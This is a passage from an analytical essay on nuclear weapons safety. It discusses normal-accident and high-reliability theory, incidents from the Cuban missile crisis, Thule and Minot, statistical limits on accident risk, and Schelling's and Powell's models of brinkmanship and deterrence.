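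Both theories were consistent with the fact that no weapon had detonated by accident, so that fact could not show which was right. Sagan therefore searched the archives for incidents that the good overall record might have hidden. If the high-reliability theorists were right, he should have found few dangerous incidents and evidence that the safeguards had worked as designed.

Sagan chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the command had strict discipline, plenty of money and every reason to fear a mistake. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he similarly argues that problems found in the United States, which has a professional military under strong civilian control, are likely to be worse in states without these advantages.

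Sagan added to the theory by stressing the limits of organisations, whereas Perrow had written mostly about the structure of technology. Organisations follow routines, accept the first option that seems good enough, and look for trouble where past experience has taught them to look. Their members also protect their own units and careers. Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* names this self-interest as one of three conditions that limit nuclear safety, because it restricts what organisations learn from accidents. The other two are tight coupling and the hidden shared failures that extra safety devices bring into complex organisations.

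### Three incidents of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis was a good period for Sagan to study, because the whole American force went on alert at once and did many things it had never done before. His cases come from the American side, so they don't include the episode aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the same crisis.

At four in the morning on 26 October, the Air Force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on a test flight scheduled before the crisis. Crews at Vandenberg had been fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it since the alert began, but this one kept its test vehicle and flew out over the Pacific on time. According to Sagan's account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know about it.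 They were busy watching the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had no warning satellites yet, so it had little chance of seeing the launch and misreading it.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they had good reason to think war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

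Shortly before nine on the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* explains that a test recording of an attack was running when a satellite came over the horizon from the direction of Cuba. The station normally received notice of passing satellites, but in Sagan's account the office that gave it had taken on other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion in Tampa.

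The Volk Field incident is close to a textbook normal accident. A nervous guard, a wiring fault and a rule against drills would each have been harmless alone, and the rule was a safety measure meant to prevent confusion. At Moorestown, too, the emergency effort to improve readiness had removed an ordinary safeguard.

A high-reliability theorist could answer that people caught both errors, and that the officer at Volk Field showed the value of local initiative. That is fair, but he improvised by using his car, and waiting to see whether a city blows up is not a sound procedure for checking a warning. None of these incidents was likely to start a war by itself. The interceptors carried weapons for shooting down bombers, and the worst plausible result was a crash or an attack on American aircraft. Sagan's argument is still supported by the number of odd combinations that appeared within a few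 days, at a time when a leader would have found a report of attack easiest to believe.

### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's chapter on redundancy concerns the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, on 21 January 1968. Thule had one of the large radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The radar had falsely reported an attack in 1960 after picking up "echoes from the moon", according to the National Security Archive. Planners also worried that if the radar's signal stopped, officers in the United States would not know whether a Soviet strike had destroyed it or a cable had broken.

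They had two backups. Sensors near the radar, part of a network called the Bomb Alarm System, would report the flash of a nuclear explosion. The Air Force also kept a B-52 circling overhead so its crew could radio whether the base still existed. The bomber was on airborne alert and carried four hydrogen bombs. Its watch over the radar was secret, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”*.

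On that day, seat cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire. The crew could not put the fire out and headed for the runway at Thule, but the plane lost electrical power and they had to bail out. One of the seven men died. The aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base, and the high explosive in all four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. More than 700 specialists worked on the clean-up, which lasted until September. Officials estimated that it removed 90% of the plutonium, according to Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026).

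Sagan asked what NORAD would have seen if the bomber had crashed on the radar at Thule and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear yield. The radar would have gone off the air, the bomber would have stopped answering, and the bomb alarm would have reported a nuclear explosion. Officers expected to recognise the start of a Soviet attack by these three signs, and an American accident could have produced all of them. The signs were not independent, because the planners had sent the bomber, which was the radar's backup, to circle above the radar with hydrogen bombs on board. A crash near the radar was also plausible, since a crew in trouble over Thule would naturally try to land there. Sagan found no evidence that the planners had considered this danger.

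The full sequence was unlikely. It required a nuclear yield from bombs whose design was supposed to prevent one, and without that yield the bomb alarm would have had no flash to report. Other radars would also have shown no missiles. Wentworth repeats a late friend's story that the aircraft barely missed the building that housed the bomb alarm's cables, which would make the escape narrower, but the story is second-hand and hard to reconcile with a crash seven miles out. The case for Sagan's reading does not depend on this story, because an unarmed aircraft could have kept the same watch with no danger that a crash would look like an attack.

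### Why a backup can make things worse

In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues use the case to show that a safety device is also one more part that can fail and interact with other parts.

Sagan's later paper about guards at nuclear sites, which Norman (2004) summarises in *With safety and security, more can be less*, lists three ways redundancy can backfire. One is a shared failure, which in a weapon can defeat two strong links at once. Norman's example is an airliner with several hydraulic lines that ran through the same piece of fuselage, so damage there cut them all.

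Another is shirking, because people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Suppose that one inspector working alone catches 90% of faults. Two who stay equally careful and err independently will together miss only 1%. If each relies on the other and catches only 60%, they will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than the single inspector. The second inspector is worth having as long as both still catch more than about 68%. (These figures are invented.)

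The remaining problem is overcompensation, in which people offset added safety by taking more risks. Managers approved the fatal launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. The Joint Chiefs of the 1950s were similarly reassured by a weapon's four separate controls, and then kept more weapons on alert. Norman adds that dedicated workers will bypass a safeguard that gets in the way of the job, for example by propping open a locked door.

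None of this shows that redundancy usually does harm. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that Sagan's arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not prove that adding more brings no substantial benefit. In a computer simulation of a simple security system, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Leveson and colleagues draw the most useful distinction, which is that duplicate parts protect well against random breakdowns but give little protection against design mistakes, because the duplicates usually share them.

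### The six missiles at Minot

Sagan's book appeared in 1993, so later events can test his claim that organisations learn badly. On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52, to be flown to Barksdale, in Louisiana, for retirement. None was supposed to carry a nuclear warhead, but the six under one wing did. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale in the morning. It stood there for about nine more hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads, which nobody at Minot had missed for some 36 hours.

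Five groups should have caught the error, but each omitted a check or did it badly: the handlers in the storage bunker, the crew that towed the missiles, the control centre that tracked them, the loading crew and the aircrew. The bomber's navigator, for example, inspected only the missiles under the other wing. If each check had independently missed one error in ten, all five would have missed the same error about once in 100,000 times. It is much more likely that the groups shared a habit of assuming someone else had looked.

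The Air Force dismissed commanders and suspended the wing from nuclear work. In March 2008 the Pentagon revealed that it had mistakenly shipped fuzing parts for Minuteman missiles to Taiwan in 2006. That June the defense secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force's civilian head and its senior general. A new command took charge of the bombers and missiles in 2009. The cheating scandal among missile officers came in 2014.

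Minot was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because it involved no obscure combination of faults. Any one of the checks would have stopped the flight if the airmen had done it as written. Official reviews attributed the incident to a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission after the Cold War, which is what a high-reliability theorist would expect when leaders stop treating safety as a priority. But Sagan doubted that an organisation can keep up that attention for decades while nothing goes badly wrong, and here the record supports him. The warning system offers a similar example. A test recording caused the Moorestown alarm in 1962, and seventeen years later NORAD's own test data put a false attack on its screens.

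The mistake at Minot went unnoticed for 36 hours but did no physical harm, largely because nothing was tightly coupled that day. The bomber was not on alert, its crew had no reason to release anything, and the warheads' safety devices worked whether or not anyone knew the warheads were there.

### Can any record count against the theory?

Critics of Perrow and Sagan complain that their theory can explain every outcome, because it treats any accident as inevitable and the absence of accidents as luck. Leveson and colleagues observe that readers could take Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or a robust, well-defended system. Perrow admitted in his book that he might have judged some industries to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he already knew how often they had accidents. La Porte, on the other side of the debate, objected in 1994 that his group had described how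 certain organisations work and had never claimed that good management makes accidents impossible.

The nuclear record looks like evidence against Perrow. Leveson and colleagues point out that his chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no accident has caused a nuclear detonation and airliners rarely crash. Mining sits low on the chart but has always killed many people.

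Perrow's partial answer is that a catastrophe requires a great deal of bad luck as well as a failure. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American government found that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years had had the same potential. None caused a similar disaster, because other conditions, such as the wind or a crowd of people nearby, were missing. A clean record is also compatible with a serious risk. If each of the 32 acknowledged American nuclear weapons accidents had carried a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would probably still have been none. This defence saves the theory from refutation, but the theory is then of little use for predicting how soon an accident will come, which a government would want to know.

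The better objection is that designers partly choose how tightly a system is coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, using separate sectors and leaving enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. They make the same point against the high-reliability school, whose model organisations were mostly loosely coupled, technically stable and, in the case of aircraft carriers, at peace. Such an organisation can cancel an operation in bad weather, while the Strategic Air Command had to be ready in any weather.

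Nuclear forces have also become less tightly coupled. Of those 32 accidents, thirty had happened by the end of January 1968, when the Thule crash put an end to airborne alert with nuclear weapons. Only two came in the next twelve years. Other changes helped, but ending these flights removed the risk of a bomb falling or crashing during them. The drop supports Perrow's account of what makes a system dangerous but weakens his claim that accidents in such a system are inevitable. Sagan drew a similar practical lesson, urging the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store weapon components apart from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilians in charge of the warheads. These measures would make the force slower and more vulnerable, so a government must decide how much of the "always" requirement it is willing to give up.

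### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools mistakenly treat accidents as the result of failures. In 1999 the *Mars Polar Lander* crashed although every part had worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected, but the software registered this as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. A system can therefore be unsafe even when it is reliable. An unreliable system can also be safe if its failures lead to harmless states, as with the W47 warheads that had jammed safing wires. The fault that would have made them useless in a war also made them very safe in a crash.

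*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) treats safety as a property of the whole system that somebody has to control. Engineers first write down what must never happen, such as a weapon launching by accident. They then identify who or what enforces each rule, from a switch to a regulator, and what feedback that controller gets about whether the rule is holding. The Vandenberg launch shows the value of looking for missing feedback and not only for failures. No equipment broke and nobody disobeyed, but the people managing the crisis did not know what their own test range was doing.

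The method still relies on someone to think of the right rules. Planners at Thule would have needed a rule that losing a monitor must not look like the attack it was there to detect, and nobody had considered that possibility. A systematic search makes such an omission less likely, but Leveson is promoting her own approach, and a few reinterpreted accidents cannot show how many future ones it would prevent.

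Leveson credits the absence of an accidental nuclear detonation to simple, conservative engineering. She cites the principles behind the exclusion region, the strong links and the weak link, which made a weapon safer by reducing the number of parts that safety depended on. This is a good answer to the claim that every safety measure adds complexity, but it does not explain the whole record. Bombs with most of these features entered production only in the late 1970s, so the bombs at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule lacked them, and there was still no nuclear detonation. Leveson wants future command systems to use as little software as possible and no AI, because engineers cannot yet show that it is trustworthy.

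### Accidents that begin in a contract

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the debate starts too late in a system's life. Perrow, Sagan and their opponents mostly examine how an organisation runs its equipment, whereas Ding looks at how the military buys its software. The military has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it near the end, when their complaints are too expensive to act on. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made during the concept stage.

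In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had the correct altitude and showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued furiously in the 1970s for displaying that rate, but he lost. The Navy's 153-page investigation report does not mention RCA.

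Three of the Patriot air defence system's twelve engagements in Iraq in 2003 were "friendly fire" incidents. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked onto another American jet, whose pilot destroyed the Patriot's radar. One of the shootdowns fits Perrow's theory well, because nearby radars following the same aircraft had produced a false missile track. But exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe, and nobody had fixed it. An accident with a known and neglected cause is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. More training for the crews would not have fixed the problem, because it was in the software.

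Ding's other cases are a 2017 destroyer collision that killed ten sailors and the 2021 airlift from Kabul. The software used in the airlift performed better, and its developers had revised it repeatedly with its users. Ding chose the four cases himself, all of them American, so they can't show how common the pattern is, and part of his evidence is engineers' recollections of arguments they lost. None of the four involves nuclear weapons, but the auditors who examined NORAD's false alarms also traced part of the trouble to how the government had bought the computers.

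Leveson and Ding agree that the early decisions matter most, but they draw opposite lessons. Ding wants developers to build in short cycles and revise the design as users report problems. Leveson calls the case for building before the requirements are clear "nonsensical" where safety is at stake. In nuclear command, Ding may be right about warning displays, because operators deal with doubtful signals every week and can tell designers what confuses them. Leveson may be right about launch procedures, since designers can't improve them by watching how crews use them in a nuclear war.

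## What near misses can and cannot prove

In a near miss, some barriers against disaster fail and at least one holds. The last barrier may have held because the system was robust or because its owners were lucky. Ford recounts that Sagan called this puzzle "the catch 22 of close calls".

Hatfield's *Luck in war* opens with remarks by two former American defense secretaries. Robert McNamara said that both sides "absolutely lucked out" in the Cuban missile crisis. Donald Rumsfeld said that the Cold War "wasn't won through fate or luck" and credited resolve and courage. The two remarks are compatible, since a determined government can also be lucky that none of its bombs went off by accident. McNamara was explaining how one crisis ended without war, and Rumsfeld was explaining how the Cold War was won.

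### What counts as luck

The sociologist Sauder defines a lucky event as one that involves chance, has important consequences and is at least partly outside the control of the people it affects. A narrower definition is more useful for weapons and warning systems: an escape was lucky to the extent that it depended on something nobody had arranged. A house is saved from an electrical fire by luck if a storm happens to bring down the power line first, but not if a fuse blows, even if every other protection has failed.

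By this definition, the escape at Goldsboro was due partly to design and partly to luck. Engineers had put the arm/safe switch in the bomb to block the firing circuit, and it did. But no one had ensured that the switch would stay undisturbed when the aircraft broke up.

The Soviet Union had assigned an officer to judge the satellite data before passing them on, but Petrov's correct report also depended partly on luck. He happened to reason that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, and sunlight on clouds happened to look like five missiles rather than two hundred. It is less clear that luck prevented a war, because his superiors might have doubted the satellites or waited for radar data even if he had reported an attack. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

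Armed forces could be said to arrange for good judgement by choosing and training sensible officers. That is fair if most officers on the same duty roster would have done what Petrov did, but if few would have, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty.

### Thirty-two accidents and 77 years

Statistics can set a limit on the risk without a verdict on each case. None of the 32 accidents on the official American list produced a nuclear yield. Suppose that every accident had the same chance *p* of producing one and that the accidents were independent. The chance of no nuclear explosion in all 32 is then (1 − *p*)³². The largest *p* compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

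*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09, or about 9% per accident.

The same method works for accidental war. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and there has been no accidental nuclear war in the 77 years since. The upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038, or about 3.8% a year.

These limits are not estimates. The true risks may be far lower, but the absence of disasters cannot show that they are.

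| Assumed risk, per accident or per year | Chance of no nuclear explosion in 32 accidents | Chance of no accidental war in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.997% | 99.992% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 93% |
| 1% | 72% | 46% |
| 3.8% | 29% | 5% |
| 9% | 5% | 0.07% |

At the official list's rate of roughly one accident a year, it would take about three million years to confirm from experience Walske's standard of a one-in-a-million risk of nuclear explosion per accident. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are only weak evidence for that standard over a risk of 1%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should, after those accidents, think the standard only 58% likely to be right.

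For war, the range of annual probabilities implies very different risks over the next fifty years. At 3.8% a year, the chance of at least one accidental nuclear war in that time would be 86%, compared with 5% at 0.1% a year.

### When the trials are not equal

Both calculations assume that the trials are equally risky and independent, and the accidents were neither. If, hypothetically, 12 of the 32 accidents involved early bombs without their cores, only 20 would count, and the limit would rise to 14%. Counting bombs instead of accidents would give more trials, but bombs that fall from the same aircraft are not independent.

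Different years are also hard to compare, because the American command system changed between 1962 and 1980. According to Ford, Sagan argued that it became more tightly coupled after the Cuban missile crisis, as the military added better sensors, computers and the ability to launch on warning. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has written on nuclear risk, argues that it is hard to say what counts as a trial. Engineers can usually tell whether a cooling pump in a power plant has failed, but crises come in every degree of severity.

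If the risk varied from year to year but the years were independent, 3.8% is still a valid upper limit on the average annual risk. But some years could have been much riskier than the average. If nearly all the danger was in ten crisis years, the record is compatible with a risk of up to 26% in each of them. The average is also a poor guide to next year's risk unless next year resembles the past.

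Near misses show how often the earlier barriers fail, which a count of disasters cannot. They provide much less evidence about the last barrier, which is tested least often. The Goldsboro accident tested Weapon 1's arm/safe switch once, and the switch worked. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a switch that fails 95% of the time under those conditions. None of the four American threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a conference that included the president, but at the same confidence level, that count is compatible with a rate as high as 53%. Any stronger claim requires knowing how the switch works or what other data the officers had.

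### Missing disasters, secret accidents and good stories

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a danger only from the cases that survived it. If a thousand worlds each faced a 3.8% annual risk of an accidental war that would leave no historians, about fifty would get through 77 years, and historians in all fifty would find no such war in their records. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that this kind of bias has shaped scholarship on nuclear weapons.

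Survivorship bias affects estimates of the risk of war much more than estimates of the risk of accidents. If a bomb had exploded in North Carolina in 1961, plenty of people would have survived to record it. Many would also survive a limited nuclear war. The years without nuclear war are therefore better evidence of a low risk of small nuclear wars than of a low risk of one large enough to destroy the societies that keep records.

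Secrecy hides other cases. Stevens wanted his history of weapon safety to circulate widely among government specialists, but Sandia classified it at a higher level than he intended. The Department of Energy also raised the classification of a shorter version he wrote. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published it, with deletions, in November 2022. Stevens mentions that by 1975 the government's Nuclear Emergency Search Team had made "two real-life partial responses", but the released text does not identify them, and they may have been to hoaxes or to something more serious. *France* (Pelopidas 2019) likewise describes several obstacles to checking claims about French nuclear command.

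Secrecy can make the record look worse as well as better, because the hidden accidents presumably also ended without a nuclear explosion. If the 700 accidents and incidents that Schlosser found were equal trials, the upper limit on the risk of a nuclear explosion would fall from 9% to about 0.4% per event. Adding minor mishaps to the list does not lower the limit for the arsenal as a whole, however, because there are also far more events. Either list is compatible with a level of danger at which about three nuclear explosions would have been expected over the period.

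Famous cases are not a fair sample either. NTI's fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* presents its scenarios as showing "how close we've come". Someone compiling a list for that purpose has no reason to include the thousands of routine warning conferences that ended without trouble. Stories also become more dramatic in the retelling, as with Brzezinski's three telephone calls and the supposed vote aboard the B-59. Official accounts can instead understate the danger, as the Pentagon's short list of accidents suggests.

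Researchers disagree about which cases to count as near misses. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and thirteen close calls involving accidental or unauthorised detonation. Other lists are longer. The total therefore depends partly on the researcher and is a poor measure of risk.

### Pelopidas and the sceptics

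Pelopidas has made the fullest case that luck mattered. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report he co-wrote for the London research institute Chatham House, concluded from declassified documents, testimony and interviews that the world had been lucky. It credited several escapes to decisions by individuals, often against protocol. Such escapes fit the definition of luck well, since no government arranges for its officers to break the rules. But the same discipline that might lead officers to act on a false alarm also prevents unauthorised use, so a force whose officers disobeyed more readily would not necessarily be safer.

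Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Leaders who think that skill alone ended the Cuban missile crisis safely may take greater risks in the next crisis. He used unpublished French sources to study how France came to interpret the Cuban crisis, and he considers France a particularly acute example of some forms of this overconfidence.

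Pelopidas later led a European research project that examined incidents in which technical failures or breaches of protocol had averted a catastrophe. In *The nuclear gamble*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, he says that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions "also thanks to luck". One well-documented case would be enough to prove this, and Goldsboro comes close. But proving that luck played a part once does not establish how large the risk was or is.

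The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and rejected the idea that luck explains why none ended in catastrophe. He concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. He also judged that none of the incidents came very close to catastrophe and that some were very far from it.

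The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support him. Officers compared the displays with direct sensor data, as they were supposed to, and no alarm reached the president. Goldsboro supports him less, because leaders and crews, however prudent, could do nothing about a bomb that was already falling. The "rare exceptions" also matter, because one failure could be enough for a catastrophe.

Tertrais could be right that no single incident came close to disaster and still be wrong that the world needed no luck, because small risks add up. If "not very close" means a 1% chance of disaster per incident, 49 independent incidents would have a 39% chance of producing at least one disaster. If it means one chance in 10,000, the figure is about 0.5%.

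Ford is sceptical about taking missiles off alert in response to the close calls. He accepts that a false alarm could lead to war, but he takes seriously the argument that de-alerting could make a deliberate war more likely. In a crisis, each side might hurry to make its missiles ready again, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike. Ford notes that opponents of de-alerting compare this with the mobilisations of 1914, when Germany felt it had to act before Russia's army was ready. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy reached a similar conclusion and kept the missiles on alert. The record of near misses cannot settle this dispute, because it contains evidence about accidents but almost none about a race to put missiles back on alert.

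### Evidence that would separate robustness from luck

A complete log of faults, sorted by the barrier that stopped each one, would be more informative than a collection of famous cases. If three successive barriers each stop nine faults in ten, then of a thousand faults, a hundred will get past the first, ten past the second and one past the third. A log showing this pattern would be good evidence of a robust system. A log would suggest luck if many faults reached the last barrier, or were stopped only because somebody improvised, like the officer who drove onto the runway at Volk Field.

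The available evidence is fragmentary and mixed. In the 18 months to June 1980, American warning conferences became rarer at each higher level of alert, falling from 147 to four to none, as one would expect if the barriers were working. At Minot in 2007, however, the same mistake got past all five checks.

To test whether another officer would have made the same judgement as Petrov, a government could present a realistic false alarm to a hundred warning officers in a simulator and count how many reported an attack. If nearly all of them recognised it as false, Petrov's judgement would look like the product of good selection and training. The test would be imperfect, because officers who know they are in a simulator do not feel the same fear. Surprising them on duty would be more realistic but could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent.

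Hardware is easier to test. Sandia's engineers could have put spare arm/safe switches through simulated accidents, as they did with circuit boards, and run stray currents through the wiring. Three hundred trials without a failure would have put the upper bound on the switch's failure rate at about 1%. For a bomb with no other working barrier, that is still ten thousand times Walske's limit.

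## Whether nuclear deterrence rested on control

Governments have accepted the risk of nuclear accidents because they believe the weapons prevent wars. The usual explanation is deterrence, in which a state refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. If deterrence works only when governments control their weapons, its apparent success since 1945 is some evidence that they have controlled them. But one influential theory holds that nuclear threats work partly because nobody fully controls what happens in a crisis.

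### The argument from conditional threats

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) argues that a threat is credible only if a country can persuade its enemies that it will punish them if they cross a red line and will not punish them otherwise. The threat is weak if the weapons may not work when needed, and if they might go off anyway, an enemy has little reason to hold back because it may be punished whatever it does. Deterrence therefore seems to need both positive control, so that weapons work when ordered, and negative control, so that they don't go off otherwise.

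A simple inequality helps to test this. A state will hold back if

(risk of nuclear war if it crosses the line − risk if it does not) × cost of nuclear war > gain from crossing.

Suppose the state would gain 1 by crossing the line and lose 100 in a nuclear war. (These numbers and those in the calculations below are invented.) The state then holds back if crossing the line adds more than one percentage point to the risk of war.

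By this reckoning, punishment has to be likely enough to deter an attack, but it does not have to be certain. Control over the weapons does not guarantee that likelihood, because a government in perfect control can still decide not to fire. In 1982 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Its leaders evidently did not expect Britain to use nuclear weapons over the islands, and better locks or radios would not have changed their minds. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy is even harder to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal.

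The requirement that compliance be safe holds up better. If the risk of war is the same whatever the enemy does, the threat gives the enemy no reason to comply. Some risk can remain after compliance, as long as defiance makes it clearly higher.

The argument also assumes that credible threats require real control, but enemies respond to the control they believe exists. No public evidence suggests that the corroded W47 warheads, or the lack of an outside launch code for Minuteman, affected Soviet decisions. A secret failure of control can therefore leave deterrence intact, though it can still cause an accident.

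### Schelling's shared risk

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the main alternative around 1960 to explain how a state could use the danger of a war that it would never choose to start. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state creates a risk that neither side can fully control. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the danger is real even though he does not want to drown.

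Schelling used the same idea to define brinkmanship. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper, where a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the rival roped to him. The usual picture is a cliff edge where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Leaders create the risk of slipping by sending troops, widening a war or introducing new weapons, and can't create it by announcement alone.

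Threatening a risk of war can also be better than threatening certain war. If a state threatens certain war and the enemy cannot stop in time, the state must either start the war or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, it has a 95% chance of avoiding war. But the risk accumulates at 1% a week, one of Schelling's figures, to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so the enemy must be able to comply quickly.

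To have this effect, uncertainty about retaliation has to come from something outside the government's choice, such as false alarms, panic, poor communication or officers acting on their own. If a government merely says that it may or may not retaliate, the enemy can guess that it will prefer not to when the time comes.

Schelling's ideal device was a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel would spin once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war, and the owner could not stop it until the enemy met the owner's demands. Even this box needs one kind of control, because it has to switch off when the enemy complies. If it might keep spinning, the enemy gains nothing by giving in. Schelling's theory does not require punishment to be certain, but it keeps Lindsay's requirement that compliance bring safety.

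### Two states raising the risk in steps

The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of brinkmanship in which states take turns to raise the risk of war or give in. In a simple example, giving in is worth zero to either state. State A values the prize at 10 and counts nuclear war as a loss of 90. It would accept a risk of up to 10% to win outright, because at that point the expected gain and loss are equal (0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90). State B values the prize at 5 and counts war as a loss of 95, so its limit is 5%.

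| Step | Who raises the risk | Risk of war in this step | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | B | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | A | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | B | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | A | 5% | 14% |

B would now have to take a 6% risk, which is above its limit, so it gives in. A wins because it was willing to run more risk, although a war would be terrible for both states. By then they have run a combined risk of about 14%, which neither would have accepted at the start. Each considered only the next step, since the earlier dangers had passed.

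If B had known A's limit, it would have given in before the first step, and there would have been no risk. B continues only because it thinks A may be about to quit. B should take the 4% step only if it is at least 89% sure that A is about to quit. This assumes that A will otherwise take the 5% step and B will then give in. The dangerous contest results from mistakes about the other side's resolve, which neither side can eliminate by improving control over its own weapons.

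In the standard model of nuclear brinkmanship, military strength hardly matters. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) assumes instead that using more force improves a state's chances of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In this model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

More risk does not always strengthen deterrence, because the defender faces it too. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) models a defender who builds conventional forces and then decides whether to fight if challenged. The danger of nuclear escalation discourages the challenger from going to war, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight, so the defender may need more conventional forces than it would in a world without nuclear weapons.

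In this model the risk grows with the length of the war, and wars last longest when the two sides are evenly matched. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that a conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* ÷ (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*))),

where *n* measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear escalation and *α* how fast conventional wars end. With *n* = 0.2 and *α* = 1, the chance is 4.8% for evenly matched armies and 1.8% if one side has a 90% chance of winning. Leaders who fear losing control thus have a reason to strike hard and finish quickly. Schram uses this to explain the Soviet Union's violent suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. The explanation depends on the assumption that time is the main source of danger. If a large first blow or hurried decisions are more dangerous, a quick war may not be safer.

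### A chosen risk and a faulty bomb

In most cases, accident-prone weapons do not help deterrence, although Schelling's theory might seem to imply that they do. A bomb with a faulty switch is dangerous whether or not the enemy crosses a line. If an enemy will hold back when crossing the line adds more than one percentage point to the risk of war, the danger from the switch does not count toward that point, because it is there either way.

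| Situation | Risk if the enemy holds back | Risk if it crosses the line | Risk added by crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain punishment, fully controlled | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| A crisis that may get out of hand | 0.1% | 3% | 2.9 points |
| Faulty weapons and no credible threat | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Faulty weapons and a crisis that may get out of hand | 3.1% | 5.9% | 2.8 points |

In this example, faulty weapons alone deter nobody, even though the total danger is as high as in the crisis that does deter. Adding them to such a crisis slightly weakens the threat and exposes both countries to a 3.1% risk even when nobody has done anything wrong. Making the weapons safer would not reduce the state's bargaining power.

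The two kinds of risk can overlap. In a crisis, more aircraft fly with weapons aboard and more crews handle them under strain, so accidents become more likely. An enemy that knows this has another reason not to cause a crisis. The same faulty switch may cause both kinds of risk, but the danger can influence the enemy only if the enemy's own behaviour changes it.

The enemy also has to see the risk. When Kennedy sent the Navy to stop ships bound for Cuba in October 1962, Soviet leaders could see that a clash at sea might start a war. But they did not know that a bear in Minnesota had nearly caused nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and American leaders did not know that the submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Either incident could have made the crisis worse, but neither could put pressure on leaders who did not know about it.

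### What leaders still decide

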